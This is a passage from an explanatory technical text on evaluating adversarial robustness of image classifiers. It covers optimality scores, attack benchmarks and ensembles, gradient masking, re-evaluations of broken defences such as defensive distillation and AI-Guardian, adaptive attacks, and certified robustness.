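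The accuracy curves show that at ε = 4, attack A reduces accuracy to 60% and attack B reduces it to 80%. At ε = 10, A reduces it to 20% and B to 40%. A is the stronger attack because it never needs a larger perturbation than B for any image, and it needs a smaller one for three images.

The area under A's curve is (0 + 3 + 6 + 9 + 14)/5 = 6.4. Both curves should end at the same ε so that their areas can be compared. A natural limit is 14, where A has fooled the model on every image. B's distance of 20 on image 5 then counts as 14, so the area under B's curve is (0 + 5 + 6 + 12 + 14)/5 = 7.4. The limit also keeps the area finite when an attack finds no error on some image.

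Cinà and colleagues convert such areas into an optimality score, which compares an attack with the best results available:

score = (clean accuracy × ε_0 − area of the attack) / (clean accuracy × ε_0 − area of the reference)

Here ε_0 is the smallest ε at which the reference leaves no image correctly classified. An attack that never succeeds below ε_0 leaves the full area, clean accuracy × ε_0, and scores 0. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1.

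In the example, A is at least as good as B at every perturbation size, so A is the reference and ε_0 is 14. The full area is 0.8 × 14 = 11.2. A removes 4.8 of it and B removes 3.8, which gives B a score of 3.8/4.8, or 0.79.

The score depends heavily on the most robust image, because that image sets ε_0. Suppose A had needed 40 on image 5 and B had needed 46, with everything else unchanged. The full area would be 32. A would remove 20.4 of it and B 19.4, so B's score would rise to 0.95. B would look much closer to the best attack, although it would be just as far behind on the other images. When a test set contains a few very robust images, even scores of 0.95 and 0.99 can hide noticeable differences on the rest.

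### AttackBench

Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but each paper uses its own models, measure of success and number of steps. AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, runs every attack on the same models and images with the same query budget, then compares the full curves of accuracy against perturbation size.

Nobody knows the true minimal distances for these networks, so the benchmark uses the smallest distance that any attack in the collection found for each image as its reference. One attack found all of these distances in the five-image example, but in practice they come from several attacks, so even the best single attack usually scores below 1.

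Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, had earlier compared attacks with a similar reference. They broke known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss, the optimiser and the use of random starts, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. Their reference curve is the lowest accuracy that any one attack reached at each level of effort by the attacker. They ranked the attacks by the area between each attack's curve and this reference. On seven data sets, the best attack depended heavily on the data, the threat model and whether the target model was robust.

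Taking the smallest distance any attack finds for each image is stricter than taking the best attack at each ε. Suppose one attack finds distances of 2 and 10 on two images and another finds 10 and 2. At ε = 5, accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but 0% using the smallest distance for each image.

AttackBench enforces the query budget by wrapping each model in code that counts forward and backward passes and stops the attack after 2,000. The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation found, whereas many attack programs return only the last one. Counting steps instead of passes would have made the comparison unfair, because some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately and so use three passes per step instead of the usual two.

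Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original developers' code. They kept the default settings wherever they could. On CIFAR-10 they used the whole test set and five models, including one with no defence and one that obscures its gradients. On ImageNet they used 5,000 images, four models and a smaller selection of attacks.

These were the two best attacks for each norm on CIFAR-10, with scores averaged over the five models:

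| Norm | Best attack | Score | Second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | FMN | 85.3% |
| l_1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | Auto-PGD | 90.9% |
| l_2 | DDN | 92.9% | Auto-PGD | 92.9% |
| l_∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD | 97.6% | Auto-PGD | 97.5% |

Auto-PGD did about as well as the minimum-norm attacks in several norms, even though it is designed for a fixed bound and had to use its queries to search over ε, but it was slower. Under l_1 on ImageNet, PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the weight of its penalty as it runs, scored 97.3%. Auto-PGD scored 98.0% but took about three times as long.

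Under l_1 and l_2, the leading attacks fell about seven points short of the reference on CIFAR-10. An evaluation that relies on one of them would overestimate the minimal distances of some images, an error that other attacks in the same collection would have corrected. A score in the 60s is poor, because even the single-step fast gradient sign method reached 62.9% under l_∞ with about 60 queries per image.

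Nearly all the highly ranked attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its magnitude does not determine how far they move. None of the attacks ranked first uses a fixed step size.

Scores also varied widely between implementations of the same algorithm. Under l_1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, but the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library, scored about 26% because its extra random starts use up its queries too soon. The gap would probably shrink with a much larger query budget, so the 26% score reflects ART's default settings under this budget more than the algorithm.

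A reimplementation can also outperform the original. On ImageNet, the AdvLib library's version of Auto-PGD scored 97% under l_∞ and 95.9% under l_2, while the original developers' code scored 39.1% and 36.2%. The original code used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio. An evaluation that gives only the name "Auto-PGD" therefore omits details that can matter more than the choice between Auto-PGD and another attack.

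Because the reference comes from the attacks in the collection, a score of 1 would mean only that no other attack in the collection did better. When someone adds a stronger attack, the reference distances shrink, and the scores of older attacks can drop even though those attacks haven't changed. The attacks may also share a weakness, since all 102 implementations use gradients and the benchmark ran them only as untargeted attacks, apart from those that try several target classes internally.

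### Attack ensembles on 30 defences

Since no single attack matched the reference, Scionis and colleagues combined several in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and measured improvement by the optimality score. They chose the ensembles on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model. The average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the ensembles were not merely fitted to the models used to choose them.

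Scionis and colleagues drew a curve for AutoAttack, the natural competitor, by running it at ten values of ε for each model and joining the results with straight lines. Wherever the real curve falls below those lines, this method makes AutoAttack look slightly weaker than it is.

The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query ensembles on the 13 held-out models. It shows the number of models on which the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack, and the average difference in estimated robust accuracy at the usual bound.

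| Norm | Whole curve | At the usual bound | Ensemble's estimate at the usual bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| l_2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l_∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower estimate of robust accuracy is better. The largest improvements came under l_2 on ImageNet, where the estimate for one model at ε = 3.0 fell from 20.3% with AutoAttack to 15.5% with the ensemble. Under l_∞, the most widely used norm, AutoAttack kept a slight advantage at its standard bound. The ensembles were at some disadvantage there because Scionis and colleagues had optimised them for whole curves, not for any particular ε.

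AutoAttack also uses fewer queries if one point on the curve is enough. On the held-out models under l_∞, it used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image, while the largest ensemble always used 12,000. However, the ensemble's queries produce the whole curve. On the most robust of these models, running AutoAttack at just two similar bounds would take more queries than that.

The three ensembles are nested, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run later. This can save work when checking whether a new model improves on an old one. Suppose the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the old model's curve after 12,000 at every perturbation size. Further queries can only lower the new curve, so it will still be below the old one at 12,000. Scionis and colleagues give a pair of CIFAR-10 models for which this happened. The comparison holds only for this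 ensemble, and the old model might still be the weaker one under a different attack.

### When the curves of two models cross

Two models' curves of accuracy against ε often cross, so their ranking depends on which bound an evaluator chooses. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) found an early example in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, which tested 16 models, most of them defended, against 15 attacks. The curves belonged to two CIFAR-10 models, one trained with ordinary PGD adversarial training and the other with TRADES, a method that explicitly balances clean accuracy against keeping predictions stable for nearby inputs.

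The PGD-trained and TRADES models switched places in accuracy twice as ε grew. On unaltered images, the PGD-trained model was more accurate, at 87.3% against 84.9%. At an l_∞ bound of 8/255, repeated sign steps reduced its accuracy to 48.3% and the TRADES model's to 56.8%. The TRADES model was still more accurate at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. The second switch matters less in practice because 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the usual bound, and the argument that the true label stays the same is much weaker at that size.

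Dong and colleagues recommended that researchers report curves as their main result. They also drew a second kind of curve, with ε fixed and the number of attack steps or queries on the horizontal axis. This curve distinguishes a model that fails after 10 steps from one that fails after 100. The two models are equally bad under the definition of robust accuracy used here, because an adversary may use any perturbation within ε, however long it takes to find. The difference would matter only if the adversary had limited computation.

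Scionis and colleagues found newer examples among their 30 defences. Under AutoAttack with the usual l_2 bound of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a model trained only against l_∞ perturbations kept 71.1% accuracy, while a model trained against three norms at once kept 58.9%. At larger bounds, the second model was more accurate. The areas under their curves were almost equal, with the second model's slightly larger, so the 12-point gap at ε = 0.5 is a misleading measure of the overall difference.

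They also used AutoAttack to rank all the models at each of ten perturbation sizes. Under l_2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking over this range. Under l_∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two.

These changes in rank occur partly because the models have similar accuracies. At the usual l_2 bound, five of the CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a model could pass all five by gaining less than two percentage points. That is not much more than the standard error of a single accuracy measured on 1,000 images, which is about 1.5 points. Rankings are also unlikely to mean much at very large ε, where most models' accuracies are near 0%. The number of places models moved is good evidence that rank at one bound is not a general measure of quality, but it does not show that the models' accuracies change dramatically relative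 to one another.

### Ranking defences by area

Scionis and colleagues adapted the AttackBench idea from attacks to defences, so that they could rank defences without choosing an ε. For each image, they found the smallest perturbation with which their ensemble of attacks fooled each defended model, and kept the largest of these values. Plotting accuracy against perturbation size from these values gives the curve of a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the best real one. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its curve divided by the area under this reference curve, so a model that was the most robust on every image would score 100%.

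The new ranking can put a different model first than the usual one does. On CIFAR-10 under l_∞, the top model had an index of 87.7%, and the next two had 83.8% and 83.7%. At 8/255, those two ranked first and second, with robust accuracies of 67.9% and 67.8% against the ensemble, and the model with the highest index ranked third with 66.7%. On ImageNet, the model that ranked first at 4/255 ranked fourth by area.

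The order hardly depended on the number of queries. It was identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries in six of the eight combinations of norm and data set, and in the other two it differed only by a tie and a few small swaps.

These areas extend to the largest distance found for any model on any image, so they include every model's full curve. Each area therefore equals the model's mean minimal distance, and dividing them all by the same reference leaves their order unchanged. The index thus ranks models by one of the oldest measures of robustness, estimated with a stronger set of attacks. Adding a better defence to the pool would lower every existing score without changing the order of those models.

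A mean gives an extra 1/255 the same weight at any distance, even when the perturbation is so large that it might change what the image shows. Suppose model P has distances of 0, 9, 9, 9 and 9 on five images, and model Q has 0, 4, 4, 4 and 40, in units of 1/255. Q has the higher mean, 10.4 against 7.2, but at 8/255 P has 80% accuracy and Q only 20%. P is therefore far better for a defender who expects perturbations of at most 8/255. An evaluator could avoid this problem by measuring the area only up to the largest ε that reliably preserves the label, but would still have to choose that ε.

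Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area is an average and does not show at which perturbation sizes a model is robust. They advise choosing between models partly by the range of perturbation sizes that matters for the application.

Their scores also depend on the pools of attacks and defences they used. They have released the pool of defences so that later models can be compared against the same reference. Because the attacks rely on gradients, a model that hides its gradients could rank higher than it should. They note that score-based and other gradient-free attacks could join the pool, because the method needs only a distance for each image, although queries would have to be counted differently. Building the ensembles also required running every attack in full on all the reference models, and the 12,000-query limit does not include this computation.

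### The case for a single bound

Despite these problems, most evaluations still use one value of ε, with good reason. With a single bound, evaluators can test a specific claim directly. If developers say that their model resists l_∞ perturbations up to 8/255, evaluators need to measure its robust accuracy at 8/255 and can ignore its behaviour at 30/255. They also don't have to decide how to weight different parts of a curve.

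Testing at a single bound also takes less computation, especially for weak models. AutoAttack can stop after its first success, whereas a minimum-norm attack must keep searching for a smaller perturbation. With 192 queries per image, AutoAttack showed that one held-out model had a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

The greatest benefit of using the same bound is probably that results can be compared. The leaderboard RobustBench has tested models from many research groups on CIFAR-10 at an l_∞ bound of 8/255, and it marks the few that used 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead. It ranks them by their lowest robust accuracy from any accepted evaluation. The table shows some of the 99 entries as they stood in April 2026.

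| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Against AutoAttack | Lowest known estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 with 300 million synthetic training images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS, a combination of two networks | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| 79 | Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
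| 99 | Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The best robust accuracy at this bound rose by almost 30 percentage points between Mądry and colleagues' network, published in 2018, and the leading entry of 2024. Using the same ε makes that progress easy to see. The newest entries in the table date from 2024, so stronger models may exist that nobody has submitted.

The comparison still depends on how strong the attacks are. MeanSparse adds an operation inside an already trained network, which raised the leading model's accuracy against AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. A version of Auto-PGD that used approximate gradients for the added operation then lowered the estimate to 73.10%, below the original network's accuracy. If the leaderboard had ranked models by AutoAttack alone, the modified network would have come first.

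The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where the task is harder and robust accuracy is much lower. The leading model there comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which added images generated by a diffusion model to the training data. RobustBench lists its clean accuracy as 75.22% and its robust accuracy at 8/255 as 42.66%. AutoAttack had found 42.67%, and another attack later fooled the model on one more image out of 10,000. Adding MeanSparse raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack to 44.78%, but the attack with approximate gradients reduced robust accuracy to 42.25%.

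A reader can sometimes tell from such a table that two models' accuracy curves cross, because clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 8/255 are two points on each curve. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has a clean accuracy of 83.08%, almost eight points above the leader's, and a robust accuracy of 41.80%, less than one point below the leader's. The leader therefore overtakes MixedNUTS somewhere between 0 and 8/255, but the two columns don't show where. If the curves cross close to 8/255, MixedNUTS is more accurate than the leader over nearly the whole range of permitted perturbation sizes, even though it ranks third.

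## How weak attacks produce false robustness claims

An attack fails on an image either because the model makes no error within ε, so that d*(x) is larger than ε, or because the search missed an error within that distance. The evaluator sees the same result in both cases and counts the image as robust.

Suppose a model has errors within ε of 60 out of 100 images, but an attack finds errors for only 10 of them. The measured robust accuracy is then 90% instead of 40%. A developer can therefore raise the measured accuracy by making errors harder to find, without moving the decision boundary farther from any image. Many published defences did this, often without their developers realising it.

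### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is the usual cause. A model masks its gradients when they don't help an attacker find errors, even though errors may be close by. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a minimal case, in which an ordinary network's final scores are rounded very finely. The rounded scores change only in small steps and are constant almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack never leaves its starting point. But the rounding barely moves the decision boundary, and an attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing the scores at two points a short distance apart, then use that estimate to continue the attack.

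Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They found three forms of it and a way around each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step such as rounding or because the arithmetic is unstable. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but uses a smooth approximation of the troublesome step on the backward pass. If the step cleans an image and returns nearly the same image, the approximation can simply leave the image unchanged.
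- Stochastic gradients come from defences that alter the input or the network at random. The gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long loop of computation before classifying. The attacker can rewrite the problem in new variables that avoid differentiating through the loop.

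All three techniques improve the search and leave ε where it was.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was an early and influential example. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then broke it with attacks that succeeded 100% of the time, and explained why most of the earlier attacks had failed.

Defensive distillation trains one network, then trains a second network of the same shape using the first one's output probabilities as labels. During training, both networks divide their logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 100, the second network has to make its logits about 100 times larger than usual to give the correct class a probability near 1. At test time the temperature goes back to 1, but the logits stay large. If the correct class's logit would normally exceed a wrong class's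 by 10, it now exceeds it by about 1,000, which is large enough that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero.

On MNIST, the reported attack success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Larger logits alone could produce this apparent gain in robustness. Carlini and Wagner point out that dividing the logits by 100 would be enough to make the oldest of the failed attacks work again, even though it changes neither the labels nor the minimal distance to an adversarial example. Their own attacks avoided the problem by using differences between logits.

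A 100% success rate with no limit on perturbation size would not prove much, so the sizes matter more. For random target classes on MNIST, distillation raised the average number of changed pixels from 16 to 19 and the average l_∞ size from 0.16 to 0.18. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average l_2 size from 0.33 to 0.60. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal, which seems to understate it a little for CIFAR-10, where the average size nearly doubled. However, an l_2 size of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is less than three grey levels per coordinate. Since these sizes are only upper bounds on the minimal distance, part of the increase may also be due to the attack working less well on the distilled network.

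Vanishing gradients explained only some of the failures. One older l_0 attack could use the logits directly, but it gave equal weight to every change in a logit, even for classes that could not become the top prediction. Larger logits made this flaw worse. The fast gradient sign method still failed with the logits divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Re-evaluations of published defences

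Other defences failed as distillation had. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

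In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. The same year, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them.

The table gives some of the drops that Athalye et al. and Tramèr et al. measured, all for an l_∞ bound of about 8/255.

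| Defence | Data set | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | CIFAR-10 | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

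Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which shatters the gradient. PixelDefend uses a generative model to make an image more typical before classifying it. Its developers dismissed an attack on the whole system as too difficult because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. For random resizing, the developers had tested attacks over small, fixed sets of resizings and called an attack over a larger range computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over random resizings and made the classifier assign every image to a target class chosen in advance.

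Two of the defences made adversarial training less effective. In Athalye and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at this bound, adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy. Adding thermometer encoding lowered that to 30%, and adding k-Winners-Take-All would have lowered it much further. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist the examples that an attack finds. If a defence keeps the attack from finding strong examples, the model trains on weak ones and doesn't learn to resist strong ones.

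Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defences of 2020 to illustrate different ideas, so the 13 are not a random sample. The earlier study is better evidence of how common the problem was, because it covered all the defences of one kind at one conference. Its attacks did not push two of those defences, both forms of adversarial training, meaningfully below their claimed robustness.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, lists gradient masking as an unresolved problem and cites two newer cases. Some training settings cause masking in models trained with TRADES, so evaluators overestimate the models' robustness. In defences that clean images with a diffusion model, the usual way of differentiating through the model gives incorrect gradients.

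### Checks that use perturbation size

Evaluators can often spot a weak attack without knowing the smallest perturbation that would fool the model, because some combinations of accuracy and perturbation size are impossible for any model. If an evaluation produces one, the attack must be at fault. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks of this kind.

An attack's success rate should not fall as ε grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. If an attack fools a model on 20% of images at one bound and 10% at a larger one, then on at least 10% of the images it failed at the larger bound even though the perturbation it found at the smaller bound would still work. Random starting points can cause tiny dips, but a large drop means the attack is searching the larger ball poorly.

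Accuracy must also fall to chance at large ε. At an l_∞ bound of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. The model gives that square only one label, so robust accuracy on ten equally common classes can be at most 10%. At a bound of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so robust accuracy is zero for every model that uses more than one label. In the l_2 norm, Carlini and colleagues note that the median distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar digit with a different label is less than 9, so a claim of robustness beyond that distance isn't credible.

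One of the 13 defences in Tramèr and colleagues' study, a classifier built from generative models, failed this check in its own paper. Its developers' attacks could not reduce accuracy on MNIST to zero even at an l_∞ bound of 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to below 50% at a bound of 0.3 by trying a few thousand random perturbations. The defence was so noisy that it had a 5% to 10% chance of misclassifying an unaltered image on each attempt.

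An iterative attack must do at least as well as a single-step attack, since it could take that step and stop. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. For a similar reason, attacks with full access to the model must beat attacks without that access. The thermometer encoding paper reported results that violated this rule. Its white-box attack left the adversarially trained version at 80% accuracy, but examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%. Carlini and colleagues advise making this comparison image by image, because an average can hide images on which only the weaker attack succeeds.

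These checks can reveal that an attack is weak, but passing them does not show that it is strong. An attack that always returned a perturbation exactly twice as large as necessary would pass both size checks, because its success would rise steadily with ε and reach 100%. But at 8/255 it would fail on every image whose minimal distance is between 4/255 and 8/255. Carlini and colleagues say that completely ineffective defences could probably satisfy their whole list.

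Researchers have nonetheless come to treat such lists as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* to this use of five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues described: single-step attacks outperform iterative ones, black-box attacks outperform white-box ones, unbounded attacks fail, random search finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss, and attack success does not rise with ε. Some defences that add random noise obscure their gradients without showing these signs.

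*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), for example, compared PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores at random nearby points. It found that SPSA did worse on every type of model but one, and concluded that the models where SPSA did worse do not mask their gradients. The comparison did reveal masking in the exception, but the conclusion about the rest is too strong. SPSA used only 16 or 32 samples for each gradient estimate, and a weak gradient-free attack will lose to PGD even on some models that do mask their gradients.

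### AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian, a defence published at a leading security conference in 2023, failed several of these checks. Carlini (2023) chose to attack it in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* partly because its published evaluation made it look obviously insecure.

Its developers reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even with an l_∞ bound of 2.0, on pixels that range from 0 to 1. No classifier can achieve that, because a bound of 1.0 already lets an attacker submit any image, including one that the model assigns to a different class. They also reported that an attacker who replaced the central 90% of an image would succeed less than 15% of the time. Carlini calls this exceptionally unlikely rather than impossible, since a model could in principle classify images by their edges. On MNIST, Auto-PGD's success rate fell from 20% at a bound of 0.75 to under 10%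 at 1.0.

Before classifying an image, the defence covers certain pixels with a fixed pattern. The developers trained the network to give shuffled labels to images with the pattern, and the defence then reverses the shuffle. It depends on keeping the covered pixels, the pattern and the shuffle secret. The developers assumed that an attacker would not know these but could compute gradients of the network and query the defended model.

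Carlini recovered all three:

1. To find the covered pixels, he changed one pixel at a time and watched the defended model's scores. If the scores stayed the same, the pattern covered that pixel. An MNIST image needs 785 queries.
2. To find the shuffle, he looked for the wrong label that was easiest to produce for each digit on the network itself. The training had made the shuffled label unusually easy to reach.
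3. To find the pattern, he used gradient descent to adjust a guess until his copy of the defence gave the same scores as the real one.

Carlini's method recovered the secret perfectly on 100 models that he trained himself. Once he knew the secret, an ordinary gradient attack made the developers' released model output the wrong label he chose 92% of the time at an l_∞ bound of 0.25, and its accuracy fell to 0%. The developers had claimed 98% robustness, but they acknowledged that the attack works. The language model GPT-4 wrote all the attack code on Carlini's instructions, though he thought he would have been faster writing it himself.

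The impossible figures showed only that the original attacks were bad. A sound defence can be poorly evaluated, so nobody could say that AI-Guardian itself did not work until someone built a better attack.

### Too few steps and too small a bound

An attack can also miss errors because it stops too early, even when the gradients are good. Huang and colleagues' study isolates this effect in 42 ordinary pretrained image models, which had no defence that might mask gradients. The study kept the images and the l_2 bound of 0.25 the same while increasing the attack from 10 steps of PGD to 200.

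In the study described earlier, survival on ViT-B/16 fell from 60.1% to 8.4%, and it was one of 17 models, out of 42, that lost at least 20 percentage points. Survival is the share of correctly classified images on which the correct class still outscores the class that was runner-up on the original image. A third class may therefore have scored highest on some of the surviving images, but a version of the test that allowed any rival class gave nearly the same ranking of models.

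The median drift in the 10-step results predicted the collapse, although the survival rate did not. Drift is how much further the margin falls under the 10-step attack than under a single step along the gradient.

Huang and colleagues examined 600 perturbations and found that almost all of the extra drop came from movement at right angles to the first gradient. High drift thus means that the attack gained a lot by turning away from its initial direction. An attack that is still finding better directions at step 10 will probably find more if it continues.

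Median drift can help evaluators decide which models need a longer test. Running the long attack on all 42 models took about 41 GPU-hours, compared with about 2 for the short one. If an evaluator could run the long attack on only 11 models, the 11 with the highest median drift would all be among the 17 fragile ones. The 11 with the highest survival would include only 5 fragile models, hardly better than the 4.5 expected from choosing at random. The result held on 11 further models and under an l_∞ bound.

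Drift still does not solve gradient masking. It is measured in units of the drop that the gradient predicts, so Huang and colleagues had to leave out images where the gradient is zero. They also tested few robust models. The four they compared with ordinary counterparts lost no accuracy at this bound when the attack ran for 200 steps instead of 10.

When an attack has converged, the results look very different from those for ViT-B/16. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks had an accuracy of 52.23% after 40 steps of PGD and 52.10% after 1,000, at an l_∞ bound of 8/255. The paper presents this as evidence that the model does not obscure its gradients. The small drop is good evidence that 40 steps were enough for that attack, but accuracy can also stay flat on a model that masks its gradients. For example, if an attack's gradient is zero on a distilled network,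 the attack makes no more progress in 1,000 steps than in 40.

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack's success rate does not rise. At an l_∞ bound of 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though an attack on one defence needed a million. Attacks without gradients often need more than 100,000 queries. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps, since a defence that only makes attacks take ten times as long does not make the model more robust.

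A robustness claim made at a small bound covers only small changes to the image, but it can still be true. Huang and colleagues chose an l_2 bound of 0.25, one-twelfth of the usual 3.0 for ImageNet, because enough images survived the short attack at that size for the models to differ. The claim that 60.1% of images survive at 0.25 was false because the attack's 10 steps were too few. More computation corrects that error, whereas a larger bound would measure robustness to larger changes.

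### Adapting the attack to the defence

Defences can fail in many ways, so no fixed attack can test them all. Evaluators design an adaptive attack after seeing the complete defence, using everything the threat model lets an attacker know. Carlini and colleagues consider this the most important part of an evaluation. Standard attacks and their default settings come from experience with older models, so their failure on a new defence is weak evidence of robustness.

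Most researchers came to accept that defences should be tested with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Almost all of the 13 defences they broke had already been tested with adaptive attacks, but in many cases the developers had reused an attack that others had adapted to a different defence.

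k-Winners-Take-All shows what adapting an attack can involve. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A minute change in the input alters which outputs survive, so the scores jump about, and the gradient describes only a tiny patch around the current point. Its developers intended this. They tested the defence with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with transferred examples, assuming that these were the strongest attacks available.

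Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current input, which smooths out the jumps and leaves the overall slope. A hundred such steps reduced the adversarially trained version's robust accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. The attack took two million gradient computations per image, a thousand times the query budget in AttackBench. The definition of robust accuracy doesn't limit an attack's computation, so the errors it finds still count.

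Sometimes the attack's objective has to change as well. The Odds are Odd proposes a defence that adds random noise to an input and rejects it if the scores shift suspiciously. It reports detecting 71.4% of attacks at an l_∞ bound of 8/255. A minimum-norm attack does badly against this defence because its result lies at the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the label. PGD also does badly because it pushes the wrong class's score so high that the noise causes an unusually large shift.

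Tramèr and colleagues chose an unaltered image from another class and searched for a perturbation that would give the attacked image the same logits. Noise then affected the two images in much the same way. The perturbed images fooled the classifier every time, and the defence detected only 17% of them. Averaging over the noise during the search reduced detection to zero. The defence's developers had also averaged over noise, but they used the ordinary PGD objective, which still produced abnormally high scores.

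Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all 13 defences. AutoAttack is still a useful minimum standard, and it exposed many false robustness claims without any tuning. But it can miss errors on an unusual model, as it did on the MeanSparse networks until someone supplied approximate gradients.

### Keeping to the claimed norm and bound

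An attacker may change anything about the search except the limits on the perturbation. A model is robust if no permitted δ causes an error, so only a permitted δ can refute a claim of robustness. Athalye and colleagues remark that finding barely visible perturbations is often easy if one ignores the stated threat model. They kept to each defense paper's norm and bound, so their successful attacks disproved the papers' claims.

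A modest claim can hold up under this rule. One of the two defences that survived their study claimed only 16% accuracy at an l_∞ bound of 0.015, well below the 70% or more that standard adversarial training reaches at that size. Their attack reduced its accuracy to 15%. The defence was not very useful, but its developers had tested it with a strong attack and reported what they found.

A successful attack in one norm is enough to refute a defence's claim to be robust in several. Carlini attacked AI-Guardian only in l_∞, at the bound of 0.25 that its developers had used.

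The norm also matters when evaluators choose attacks. The k-Winners-Take-All paper measured accuracy within an l_∞ bound, but some of its attacks were designed to minimise l_2 size. Such attacks concentrate the change on a few coordinates, so they tend to break an l_∞ bound. Accuracy under them should have been much higher than under proper l_∞ attacks, but it was often within a few points. Tramèr and colleagues took this as another reason to doubt that the l_∞ attacks were working.

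A defense that works much better in one norm than in another may owe its apparent robustness to a weak attack. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compared CIFAR-10 classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with conventionally trained ones. The classifiers trained by reinforcement learning held up much better against PGD in l_2, but in l_∞ the difference was never more than four percentage points. The paper's explanation is that this kind of training disrupts the gradient, and that l_∞ attacks are less affected because they use only the gradient's signs. If so, the l_2 advantage may come more from PGD failing to find adversarial perturbations than from the smallest such perturbations being larger. The l_∞ result can't prove this, because the l_2 and l_∞ balls contain different perturbations. An attacker could test the l_2 claim directly by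 searching with sign steps, or without gradients, and counting only the errors caused by perturbations within the l_2 bound.

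## Proving that no perturbation within the bound succeeds

A failed attack, however well adapted to the model, cannot show that the model makes no errors within ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, contrasts a failed search with a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the prediction. A certificate for radius r proves that the minimal distance d*(x) is at least r, a lower bound that no attack can give.

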